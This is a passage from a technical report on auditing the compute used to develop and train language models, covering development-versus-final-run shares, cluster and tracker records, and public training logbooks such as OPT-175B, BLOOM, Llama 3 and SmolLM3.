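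**(2 × 9.6) ÷ (2 × 9.6 + 90.4) = 17.5% of the FLOP**

and MiniMax's 22.6% becomes 37%. Final runs are still the minority, but by a good deal less.

### Two percentages with different denominators

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have published two figures for their own models, using internal measurements that outsiders lack. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) gives the first, which covers the institute's earlier OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the power drawn by one machine in each run and scaled it up to all machines. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the final training runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so they reported that development used about 50% as much energy as final training.

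*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Development took 6.85 million GPU-hours, which the paper reports as 82.2% of the total, and the final runs took 1.49 million.

The 50% figure is development compute divided by compute for the final runs alone, while the 82.2% figure is development compute divided by the total for development and final runs. Either kind of ratio can be converted into the other.

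| Models and unit | Development ÷ final runs | Development ÷ both together |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models, electricity | 0.50 | 33% |
| Olmo 3, electricity | 4.2 | 80.9% |
| Olmo 3, GPU-hours | 4.6 | 82.2% |

Development went from using half as much electricity as the final runs to using more than four times as much. In the 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues describe this as a rise from about 50% to 82.2% of total compute, but the 50% is relative to the final runs alone, which makes the increase look much smaller than it was.

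Development's 33% share also depends on what counts as a final run. The 913 megawatt-hours counted as final runs include 84 for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Those look like side runs, and counting them as development would raise its share to about 40%.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own experiments to choose settings and data. Their figures for Olmo 3 show that compute is spread unevenly across the stages.

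| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and choice of data mix | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Training on worked examples | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on better and worse answers | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |

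Mid-training follows pre-training and uses higher-quality data. The final mid-training runs were small, but the team used about 39 times as much compute on experiments to decide what should go into them.

Extra stages can't be the whole explanation, though. For pre-training alone, development took more than twice as much compute as the final runs, while for the earlier models' entire pipeline it took half as much. The team may have experimented more before pre-training, or it may have kept better track of its experiments. The totals by stage don't show which explanation is right, and they don't separate failed runs from ablations.

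The 8.34 million total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate synthetic training data on a different supercomputer. Adding the two figures would make little sense because that machine's AMD chips are less powerful than the NVIDIA chips in the main cluster. Emissions allow a rough comparison, with 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide from generating the data and 647 tonnes from all the final runs. The European Commission's rule would count the compute used to generate the data only if the data isn't public.

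GPU-hours, like dollars, are not a direct measure of FLOP. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, some chips generated answers and others updated the model, and the second group sat idle about 75% of the time. The low utilisation of experiments would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because a poorly used chip performs fewer operations in each hour. Morrison and colleagues cite the same low utilisation as a reason to think the gap would be larger.

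### Counting run by run

None of this shows how many runs make up the development total or how large they were. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, could answer that for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model for spoken conversation. Kyutai, the Paris research lab that built Moshi over nine months, gave them logs of 3,534 separate runs.

Moshi's main model started from the weights of Helium, a text-only language model that Kyutai had trained for the purpose, so Helium's final run is an ancestor of Moshi. A separate tokenizer turns sound into tokens and back, and a speech generator produced some of the training data. All the recorded runs used identical machines, so López-Rauhut and colleagues defined a run's compute as its duration multiplied by its number of GPUs. The whole project, including Helium, used 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372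 GPU-years.

They classified the logged runs by component and training phase, and also by purpose:

- debugging;
- failed runs, which performed so badly that the team didn't use them even to choose hyperparameters;
- core development, including design work on ideas that the team later dropped;
- the final run for each component and phase;
- ablations and safety analyses, mostly done after the final model was ready.

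Some of these categories require judgement. A run with a bad learning rate might count as a failure, or as part of a sweep that taught the team something. Debugging is similarly hard to separate from early experimentation. López-Rauhut and colleagues thank one of Moshi's developers for extracting the data and answering their questions about how to interpret it, so they seem to have needed help from someone who was there to sort the runs. An auditor would need the same help, and the people providing it would have an interest in the answer.

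Core development took 75% of the compute, and the final runs took less than 4%. Debugging and failed runs together took about 13%. The paper gives 8% for ablations and safety work in some places and 11% in others, so about a tenth is a reasonable estimate.

The runs varied enormously in size. Leaving Helium out, the 13% of runs that took more than about one GPU-month used 89% of the compute. Nineteen runs took more than three GPU-years each and together used 30%. Another 42% of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and added almost nothing to the total.

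Failed runs and ablations used similar amounts of compute, although there were 1,472 failed runs and only 80 ablations. That is a ratio of about 18 to one, though the paper's summary gives it as ten to one. Kyutai stopped most failed runs quickly, and only four exceeded one GPU-year. Thirteen ablations did, because many ablations repeated compute-intensive pre-training with one element changed. If each group used a tenth of the total compute, the average ablation took nearly half a GPU-year and the average failed run about ten GPU-days.

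Kyutai tested its models periodically during training, and this testing took 10% of the compute across the logged runs. The Commission exempts diagnostic work, so an auditor who starts from chip-hours would have to subtract the compute used for testing.

Even with this much cooperation, the record has gaps. For Helium, Kyutai supplied only the total compute for development and for final training, with no logs of individual runs. Kyutai also rented extra machines elsewhere for three months, which López-Rauhut and colleagues left out because they lacked details. They also had no electricity measurements for individual runs, so they assumed the same average power for every run.

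The cluster's capacity gives a rough check on whether the records are complete. Its 127 machines, with eight GPUs each, could supply about 6.7 million GPU-hours in nine months. The recorded project accounts for roughly half of that. Other customers or projects may well have used the rest.

#### Why Moshi's share is so low

Moshi's final runs used a much smaller share of total compute than Olmo 3's. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that speech models that listen and talk at the same time were new, so Moshi's team had little earlier work to rely on. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for Helium, a fairly standard language model, and about 40 times for the main speech model.

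Nearly all of Kyutai's exploration also took place within the project because it was a new lab. An established developer can reuse what it learnt from earlier models, so its records for the latest model will show less exploration. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier have a similar advantage because they can copy what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with that idea, but Z.ai's is not.

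Which work researchers count can matter just as much. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite an estimate that the final run of BLOOM, an older open language model, took 31% of the compute, but that estimate covers only project work done on the same cluster as the final training.

### How far the rule can move a total

The last column below gives the factor by which a total grows if it includes all recorded development instead of only the final runs.

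| Developer or project | Unit | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | Dollars | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | Dollars | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Earlier OLMo models | Electricity | 67% | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% | over 25 |

The whole-project rule gives a compute total roughly these factors times the total under the surviving-work rule. The Commission's rule will often give a result near the lower end of that range, because it exempts lessons learnt by humans.

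A factor of 5.6 can change a model's legal status. If a model's ancestor runs used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, and its development took the same share of chip-hours as Olmo 3's, a whole-project count would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. This assumes that the development chips had the same utilisation as those in the final runs. At half that utilisation, the total would be only 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor applying a wide rule therefore needs utilisation figures for the experiments, and can't rely on scaling up the final run's compute by its share of chip-hours.

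The Olmo 3 factor also describes a family of models. The ancestor runs of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 1.22 million GPU-hours. Adding all 6.85 million GPU-hours of the family's development would multiply that total by 6.6, while adding only a share proportional to the model's final runs would multiply it by 5.6. Sources also differ slightly on the final run. Morrison and colleagues give 1.05 million GPU-hours for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model, about 7.5% more than the figure calculated from the chip-days in the Olmo 3 technical report.

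### Which runs to check first

If other projects resemble Moshi, an auditor could check the total without verifying most of the runs. About 460 of Moshi's runs exceeded one GPU-month. An auditor who verified those and missed the other 3,000 or so would still account for 89% of the compute outside Helium, and the missing 11% is well within the Commission's 30% tolerance. One GPU-month is tiny at the scale of GPT-4.5, so the cut-off would have to be higher for larger developers.

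Chip time is a better way to find the important runs than model size. In the 2025 OLMo data, experiments on 7- and 13-billion-parameter models made up 65% of the development runs and 68% of the GPU-hours, so selecting the larger models would hardly have narrowed the search.

The auditor has to rank whole runs rather than individual jobs, because a run that crashed often may consist of jobs that are each too short to attract attention. A developer could also split a large run into small pieces on purpose. The auditor should group jobs that loaded each other's checkpoints into runs before sorting by size.

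An auditor also can't tell from a run's size whether it belongs to the released model's lineage. Each fine-tuning run for Moshi's main model took less than one GPU-month, yet one of them produced weights that Kyutai released. Auditors should trace every ancestor of the release, however small, and use chip time to decide which of the side runs to examine.

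## What records does a training run leave behind?

A training run leaves records in the cluster's scheduler, the code repository, an experiment tracker, the checkpoints, the model registry and the data store. Developers keep these records to manage their clusters and repeat their experiments. No single record connects a released model to all the chip time used to produce it, so an auditor has to combine several.

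| Record | Usually created by | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | The scheduler, automatically | How much chip time did each job take? |
| Configuration and code commit | Engineers | What was the job set up to do, and from which weights? |
| Experiment tracker | The training program | Which jobs form one run, and what happened in it? |
| Checkpoint | The training program | Which weights existed at a given step? |
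| Model registry | An engineer or a release script | Which checkpoint became the release? |
| Data manifest | The data team's scripts | What did the model train on? |

### Scheduler accounting

Of a cluster's records, the scheduler's job records come closest to measuring how much compute was used. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, can log every job automatically. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, lists more than 100 fields. An auditor mainly needs the start and end times, the machines and chips that Slurm allocated, the job's final state and the command that launched it.

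By default, the command omits many records. When Slurm requeues an interrupted job, the job keeps its ID, but each execution gets its own identifier (a SLUID) and a new submission time. The command shows only the latest execution unless the user asks for duplicates. Its defaults also limit results to the current day and the local cluster, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. An auditor should ask for the exact query along with its output, or better, run the query.

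The manual describes commands for editing a job's comments and one of its exit codes afterwards, but none for editing its times or allocation. Someone with the database password could presumably change those too. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, which documents the database settings, Slurm keeps job records forever by default. Deleting records is simpler than editing them, because an administrator can set a time limit after which Slurm deletes them. Slurm archives them first only if the administrator has also turned archiving on. The database also records when machines were down, which helps an auditor tell broken chips from idle ones.

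### Eleven months of job records at Meta

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) analyses 11 months of Slurm data from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 NVIDIA A100 chips between them. The data cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. The paper breaks down the larger cluster's jobs by final state.

| Final state | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
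|---|---|---|
| Completed | 59.8% | 15.7% |
| Failed, no hardware cause identified | 23.7% | 21.1% |
| Failed because of hardware | 0.2% | 18.7% |
| Preempted by a higher-priority job | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| Cancelled | 4.2% | 14.2% |
| Requeued | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Timed out or ran out of memory | 0.7% | 2.4% |

An auditor who counted only completed jobs would miss 84% of the chip time. Much of that time may still have produced weights that survived, because a job that crashes after three days usually leaves a checkpoint from its last hour. A job's final state doesn't show how much of its work survived or, if someone cancelled it, why. The engineer might have been rolling the run back, abandoning it, or stopping it because the model was good enough.

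Slurm also has no standard field for which training run a job belongs to. Meta's clusters limit jobs to seven days, so a month-long run has to span several jobs, possibly with different IDs. One job on 1,024 chips failed and went back into the queue 35 times. Slurm's default query would show only one of its 36 executions.

Kokolis and colleagues estimated how much work the hardware failures destroyed. On the larger cluster, jobs using between 2,049 and 4,096 chips lost 0.47% of the cluster's total compute, the most of any size group. Because they had no reliable way to track lost work or restart time across so many jobs, they assumed that every job saved a checkpoint hourly and so lost half an hour of work on average when it failed.

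The loss matters more for a single large run than for the whole cluster:

**Share of time lost ≈ machines × failures per machine per day × half the checkpoint interval in days**

The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days. A job on 4,096 chips uses 512 machines, so it would fail about 3.3 times a day. With hourly checkpoints it would lose about 1.7 hours of work a day, or 7% of its chip time. The failure rate can come from the scheduler, but the checkpoint interval has to come from other records.

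An auditor can also use failure rates as a rough check on whether the job records are plausible. Olmo 3's main phase ran for 35 days on 1,024 chips. At the larger Meta cluster's average rate, a run of that size would have about 29 hardware failures. The rate on that cluster varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days, so 11 to 78 failures would be unsurprising. Newer chips may fail at different rates, but records showing a single uninterrupted job would need an explanation.

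The Meta data also pass a simple completeness check. In 11 months, 24,000 chips can supply about 190 million chip-hours. Jobs occupied 83% of one cluster and 85% of the other, so they used roughly 160 million chip-hours, which fits the reported total. The data don't give a FLOP count, though. Kokolis and colleagues left out the share of peak speed that jobs achieved because that measure is difficult to apply across a whole cluster.

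### Configurations and code

A launch configuration is a file of settings such as the model's size, the batch size, the data to read and the checkpoint to load. It gives the auditor the parameter count for the compute formula and shows which weights the run started from. Engineers usually keep configurations with their code in Git, a version-control system that gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier calculated from its contents. A commit identifier in a run's record therefore specifies the exact code and settings, except for any uncommitted edits. However, people with enough access can rewrite a repository's history, and commit dates come from the author's own computer.

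The configuration file in the repository may also differ from what ran. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration*, which documents a training pipeline for the company's Nemotron language models, shows how a user can replace the input model from the command line, so the file could list one parent while the job loaded another. Slurm keeps the command that submitted each job, but it stores the full script and environment only if an administrator enables those options. Stored scripts take up a lot of space, and Slurm deletes them on the same schedule as the job records. In SchedMD's support discussion *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (2025), an employee pointed out that administrators who store scripts may want to delete records sooner. A cluster with more detailed records may therefore keep them for less time.

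### Experiment trackers

An experiment tracker is software that collects settings and measurements from the training program as it runs. MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial product, are two of the best known. Each run has an identifier, under which the tracker stores the configuration, the training loss at each step and links to files. The loss curve can show an auditor where a run repeated steps or changed direction. Anyone who can write to the project can usually add to these records, since the tracker accepts whatever numbers the program sends.

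MLflow's "parent run" field groups related runs, such as all the trials in a hyperparameter sweep. It doesn't mean that a child run started from the parent's weights.

A restarted job may appear as the same run or as a new one. W&B continues the old run if the restarted program supplies its identifier. In automatic mode the program doesn't have to supply it, but the job must restart in the same directory on the same file system. Otherwise W&B creates a new run, so a training effort with 20 restarts could be recorded as 21 runs with no obvious link between them.

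Rollbacks can leave even less trace. W&B's "rewind" feature cuts a run's history back to a chosen step and records new steps under the same identifier. The original history survives as an archived run, which the auditor can find through the "Forked From" field. An export of the current runs alone would show a smooth curve and none of the discarded steps. W&B's *Fork a run* describes a related feature that creates a new run sharing the source run's history up to the fork, so adding up the steps of both runs would count the shared part twice. Both features are still in preview, so in most existing records a rollback probably appears as an ordinary new run that starts from an earlier step.

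#### Links between runs and files

Trackers can also record lineage. W&B's *How can I find the artifacts logged or consumed by a run?* describes a graph whose nodes are runs and files (which W&B calls artifacts). A run produces a checkpoint, which another run can then use. NVIDIA's Nemotron pipeline works this way, with separate versioned entries for the data and for the model after each stage of training, so a user can trace the final model's lineage.

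But the W&B graph contains only the files that the code marks as inputs or outputs of the run. If a program loads a checkpoint directly from a path on disk, the graph has no link to the parent, and the model looks as if it started from random weights. So the auditor has to compare the graph with the configuration and the program's own log.

#### Deleting a run

Users can delete W&B runs in the web application or with a few lines of Python. W&B's *How can I recover deleted runs?* says they can restore a run within seven days of deleting it. W&B's *Delete runs* says that if they also delete the run's files, those files are permanently lost, even if someone later restores the run or the model registry links to them. When a user deletes an MLflow run, MLflow by default marks it as deleted but keeps the data until somebody runs a clean-up command.

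W&B also keeps an activity log for an organisation's administrators. Among other actions, it records deletions of single runs, batches of runs, files and whole projects, according to W&B's *Track user activity with audit logs*. On the shared cloud service, W&B provides the log only to customers on its Enterprise plan. For an auditor looking for missing side runs, this log may be more useful than the runs that remain. A deletion entry shows that a run existed, but it can't restore the run's measurements. The audit trails that drug manufacturers must keep, by contrast, preserve earlier values.

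### Checkpoints

The training program writes checkpoints automatically, usually at fixed intervals. A full checkpoint contains the weights, the optimiser state, the step number, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. With all of these, a restarted job can continue almost as if it had never stopped, and an outsider could try replaying part of the training. Some programs don't save the data position, so a restarted job may read the same text twice.

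A checkpoint is stronger evidence than a log entry because it contains the weights, which take computing to produce. Its labels are much weaker evidence because anyone who can write to the storage can change the step number or rename the file. They can also delete the checkpoint.

Developers routinely delete all but a few checkpoints because the files are so large. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, which developers often use for releases. A training checkpoint commonly holds the weights and two running averages in 32-bit format, which comes to 840 gigabytes. Saving one every hour for 60 days would take 1.2 petabytes.

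### Registries and data manifests

A model registry is a catalogue of named model versions, which an auditor can use to identify the checkpoint that became the release. An engineer or a script adds each entry, and people with permission can change it. W&B's *Lineage graphs and audit history* describes a registry that displays the files and runs behind a model and keeps a history of changes to each collection. Labels such as "latest" or "production" move from one version to another, so an auditor should ask for the version number.

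A data manifest lists the files in a training set, ideally with each file's size, token count and checksum (a short code used to detect changes). It provides evidence for the token count in the compute formula. For synthetic text, the manifest should also name the model that generated the text and give the number of discarded samples, because the Commission's rule can require both.

Training sets are usually too large to copy into a tracker. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for users of a Harvard research cluster, recommends storing only a reference with the path and checksum, and naming an explicit version of the data instead of the latest one. If someone later deletes the files, an auditor will still have the checksum but no data to check it against.

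### Joining the records

Auditing would be much easier if the training program wrote a short entry for each checkpoint, with pointers to all the other records. This invented example is from the main run of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier.

```
checkpoint     main-02 / step 265,625
file hash      9f2c...71e0
parent         main-02 / step 250,000
run            main-02
jobs           cluster-a/81204 (two executions), cluster-a/81377
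chip time      4,096 chips x 19.5 hours
tokens         250 billion since parent; 4.25 trillion in total
code, config   commit 4be1d07; main-02.yaml
data           manifest version 7, hash 51dd...a8
```

Each entry adds one node to the lineage graph and an arrow to it from its parent. A merged checkpoint would have two parents. The compute on this arrow is 6 × 70 billion × 250 billion, or 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of peak, that would take about 73,700 chip-hours. The scheduler recorded 79,900, so about 8% of the chip time didn't go to useful steps. Losing 45 minutes to each of two interruptions would account for the difference.

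If the entries are complete, a program can trace the release's ancestors automatically, and any entries it doesn't reach belong to side runs or discarded steps. Someone still has to explain any scheduler jobs that don't appear in any entry.

### Where the links break

Few developers are likely to have records this tidy. When a resumed run gets a new identifier, the auditor can link its jobs by checking which checkpoint each one loaded. Developers can prevent the problem by storing the tracker's run identifier in the checkpoint, so that a restarted job loads it with the weights.

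Step counters cause a different error because many training programs restart the count at zero when a new stage begins, often with a different batch size. An auditor who multiplied the final checkpoint's step number by its batch size would count only the last stage. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model, the resulting estimate would be 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of the true figure. To avoid this error, the sample entry gives a running total of tokens.

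If the developer has deleted intermediate checkpoints, their entries and file hashes can remain in the lineage graph. The graph then still looks complete, but the auditor can't test the links on either side of a missing checkpoint. Keeping the checkpoints at the start and end of each stage, and at every branch and rollback, would preserve most of the evidence while using a small fraction of the storage needed to keep them all.

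Different clusters may keep their job records in different databases, and each database may have its own job 81204. Slurm can also reuse a job number within one cluster once its counter reaches the maximum. SLUIDs are unique only within one accounting system, so the entry also needs the cluster's name. A rented cluster may use a different scheduler, and its owner may delete the records when the contract ends.

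### Standards that could carry the records

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, offers a common format for histories like these. Its graphs have three kinds of node: entities (such as checkpoints and datasets), activities (such as jobs) and agents (the people or organisations responsible). Named relations connect the nodes. For example, a job *used* one checkpoint and *generated* another, which *derives from* the first. PROV can also record that an entity was deleted, so a pruned checkpoint could stay in the graph. It has no built-in field for FLOP or chip-hours, but it allows extra attributes, which developers and auditors would need to agree on.

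yProv4ML, a Python library from the University of Trento, applies PROV to machine learning. The programmer adds logging calls much like MLflow's, and the library writes the run's settings, measurements and files as a PROV graph. An auditor could then read records from different developers with the same software. The content would be no more reliable than before, because the library still depends on what the training code passes to it.

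SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses reliability more directly. It is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software, from which inputs and on which platform. Its lowest build level requires only that the record exist. Higher levels require the build platform to sign the record, and then to keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. In AI training, the cluster's control software would sign each entry, and the training script couldn't forge one. That would help against a careless or dishonest engineer, but much less against a dishonest company that owns the cluster and controls the key.

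The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a narrower scheme for signing models. Its software calculates a hash for every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can check that a download matches what the developer signed.

#### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit gives a completely different code, and finding two files with the same code is practically impossible with a modern method such as SHA-256. If a checkpoint matches a hash calculated in March, the file hasn't changed since then. The match doesn't show how the file was made, how much compute it took or which checkpoint came before it.

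A hash mismatch between the final checkpoint and the released files doesn't prove that they contain different models. Developers often convert weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers before release, or split them into different files. Either step changes the hashes, although the model is essentially the same. To connect the final checkpoint to the released files, the lineage graph therefore needs an entry for each change, with the hashes before and after.

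A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular key approved a particular hash. The signature is valid even if the developer signed an entry that lists the wrong parent. It also doesn't prove when the developer signed, unless an outsider adds a trusted timestamp or the signature goes into a public log. Even then, the date shows only the latest time the record could have been created.

Outside timestamps would still make rewriting the records much harder. Suppose a developer sends a regulator a hash of its run list every week. If it later deletes a run from a list it hashed in March, the list will no longer match that hash. A run that was never listed causes no mismatch, so an auditor would have to look for its chip-hours in the scheduler's records.

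## What do public training logbooks show about restarts and lost compute?

A few developers have published their training logs, including the crashes and mistakes. In these logs, crashes, downtime and slow running take up from under 10% to almost half of a run's chip time. Developers also discard a lot of finished work on purpose. An outsider can add up that work only if the developer recorded each abandoned attempt separately.

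### Where OPT-175B's two months went

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. It later published its engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

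They also estimate more than 70 automatic restarts by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of machines they replaced, which was over 100. The estimate holds only if each restart replaced about one machine. The scheduler's records could have given the number directly.

In addition to these, the team rolled back the run when the loss (the measure of the model's prediction errors) shot up. They lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint from which the run seemed likely to recover. They also tried a different optimiser and switched back when progress stalled. The paper plots the learning rate they used, so an outsider can see roughly when they intervened, but it doesn't give the number of rollbacks or the steps they discarded.

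A simple calculation shows how much time all this took:

**Ideal time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)**

Meta put the run's total at 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP, and each chip reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 992 chips would need 34 days of uninterrupted computing. The run lasted 63 calendar days, so the chips spent about 54% of that time on work that was kept. One of the lead engineers has given the length as 56 days, which would raise the share to 61%. Meta has also given the number of chips as 1,024, which would lower the two estimates to 52% and 59%. All of these are slight underestimates, because 147 trillion was the highest speed reached, not the average.

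Meta's total of 4.30 × 10²³ is also higher than the 3.15 × 10²³ that the shortcut formula gives for 300 billion tokens. A detailed count using the model's 96 layers and their width comes to about 3.2 × 10²³. Adding a second forward pass brings that count to 4.30 × 10²³, so Meta's total almost certainly includes recomputation. The 63 days then divide roughly as follows.

| Use of the time | Days |
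|---|---|
| Training steps that survived | 25.6 |
| Recomputation within those steps | 8.5 |
| Discarded steps, idle chips and slow running | 28.9 |

Chips perform operations during recomputation and discarded steps, but not while idle. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both leave out recomputation, so they would count only the first row. To find how many operations the chips performed, an auditor has to split the last row into idle time and discarded steps. The total would stay at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips had been idle for all 28.9 days, and would be 7.9 × 10²³ if they had spent all that time on steps the team later discarded. The pauses for testing rule out the top of that range, but the published totals don't narrow it much further.

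To narrow it, the auditor would need the last step before each stop and the step from which the run resumed:

**Discarded operations = (last step reached − step resumed from) × operations per step**

Idle time is the time between the end of one job and the start of the next. At full speed, OPT-175B took about 20 seconds per step, so each hour of discarded training is about 180 steps.

An outsider could also get the number of tokens wrong. Zhang and colleagues' training set contained roughly 180 billion tokens, but the training schedule covered 300 billion, so the model must have been trained on much of the text more than once. Multiplying the parameters by the size of the dataset would give a compute estimate 40% too low.

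### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained in 2022 by BigScience, a research collaboration launched by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the model was trained on 350 billion tokens, using 384 A100 chips over 3.5 months. Hugging Face's model card adds that another 32 chips were kept in reserve, which explains why BigScience's launch announcement (2022) lists 416 chips for training. The reserve comes to about 80,000 chip-hours over the run. An auditor subtracting recorded jobs from the cluster's total would find those hours unassigned unless the developer had recorded the reserve.

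OPT-175B and BLOOM used the same kind of chip, so their useful operations per chip can be compared directly. Dividing the shortcut total by the number of chips and the calendar time gives about 58 trillion useful FLOP per chip per second for OPT-175B and about 100 trillion for BLOOM. GLM-130B, which a group at Tsinghua University trained the same year, comes to about 80 trillion, based on 400 billion tokens, 768 A100s and 59 days. The calculation needs only four public numbers, but it can't distinguish a run that kept crashing from one with slow code.

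BigScience published its training curves while the model was still training, which is more useful to an auditor. Its *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) has entries from the first day, 11 March, and BigScience was still adding them on 2 July. Anyone could have saved a copy in April, so if BigScience had removed a bad week in July, somebody might have noticed. Meta's logbook lacks this protection because Meta published it only after training had ended.

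### Llama 3 and the cost of each interruption

Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest model on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected. Even so, the paper reports that effective training took up more than 90% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* treats the 54 days as the whole run, but that seems too short. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 16,384 chips about 68 days at 40% of peak speed, even without interruptions. Meta's paper describes the 54 days as a snapshot, so the failure figures leave out part of the run.

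The article does explain where the time goes. To the work lost in each failure, it adds the time spent saving checkpoints:

**Share of time lost = time to save ÷ interval + failures per hour × half the interval**

With one failure every three hours and 2.5 seconds to save a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is about four minutes, which loses 2.1% of training time. This figure models what Meta could have achieved rather than measuring what it did, and it excludes recovery time. Epoch AI estimates that each recovery takes about five minutes. Over 419 failures, that adds 35 hours, or another 2.7% of the 54 days. The total is nearly 5%, which is consistent with Meta's claim of more than 90% effective training time.

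If Meta lost just under 10% of its training time on Llama 3, each interruption took about 17 minutes on average. For OPT-175B, dividing the missing 28.9 days by about 105 restarts gives 6.6 hours each, although some of that time went to rollbacks. OPT-175B's hardware was also less reliable, with a restart about every 14,000 chip-hours, compared with an unexpected interruption about every 50,000 for Llama 3. But most of the improvement between the two runs came from faster recovery.

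A small share can still be a lot of compute. Ten per cent of 54 days on 16,384 chips is 2.1 million chip-hours, well over the 1.22 million used in all the ancestor runs of Olmo 3 Think 32B.

### SmolLM3, which started again

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives this breakdown of the model's pre-training.

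| Work | Chips | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Everything outside the main run adds up to 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the total. The playbook's text gives 20 days for the first group of ablations instead of 15, which would raise the total by 5%. The GPU-hours are round numbers of chips multiplied by round numbers of days, so they reflect the time reserved, not the total used by the jobs that ran.

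The table's ablation figures can be checked roughly, though. The team ran more than 100 ablations. A typical ablation with a 1-billion-parameter model took about 300 GPU-hours, and a full-size one on 100 billion tokens would have taken about 2,000. The table implies an average of about 1,150 GPU-hours or a little less, which is plausible for a mixture of the two.

#### The restart after a trillion tokens

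The team launched the main run three times. In the first attempt, training speed fell sharply because the shared storage had started moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. The team copied the data onto each machine, then found another slowdown in the program that fed it to the model. The second attempt ran smoothly for two days and reached about 1 trillion tokens.

The loss curve looked normal. The team found the problem by testing checkpoints and comparing them with saved ones from SmolLM2, their previous model. The new model was doing worse at the same point in training, even though it was almost twice the size.

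The cause was a bug in how the program set the starting weights. Each copy of SmolLM3 was split across two chips, and both used the same random seed (the number that determines a sequence of random values). This made the starting weights on the two chips correlated when they should have been independent. The team confirmed this by training a smaller model with and without the split. They then fixed the seeds and restarted from new random weights.

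The discarded attempt took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 9% of the final pre-training total. It counts as a side run because none of its weights are in the release. At the speed the team reports, it would have used about 20,000 GPU-hours, so it probably accounts for a little under half of the "restart and debugging" row. An outsider looking only at the successful run would find no sign of it.

#### Twenty-four days or thirty

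Hugging Face's launch announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), says the model took 24 days to train on 384 chips, while the playbook says 30 days. The two figures can both be right, because the playbook gives a speed of 13,500–14,000 tokens per second, evidently per chip, and 11.1 trillion tokens at that speed take 24 days. The playbook says the 30 days include downtime. They may also include shorter phases such as training on long texts.

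The difference matters if an auditor calculates compute from chip time. Thirty days at 30% utilisation, the team's planning figure, gives 2.95 × 10²³ FLOP, while the shortcut formula gives about 2.0 × 10²³. The hardware estimate is 46% higher, which exceeds the Commission's 30% tolerance even without any concealment.

The table leaves out a spare machine, which ran tests and development jobs but was kept loaded with data so that it could immediately replace a broken one. Over 30 days, its eight chips had 5,760 GPU-hours available, equal to 2% of the main run. The table also leaves out post-training. Hugging Face made the released model by averaging several post-trained checkpoints and then mixing in an earlier one at a weight of 10%, so the model has several parents in its lineage graph.

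### Marin, which carried on

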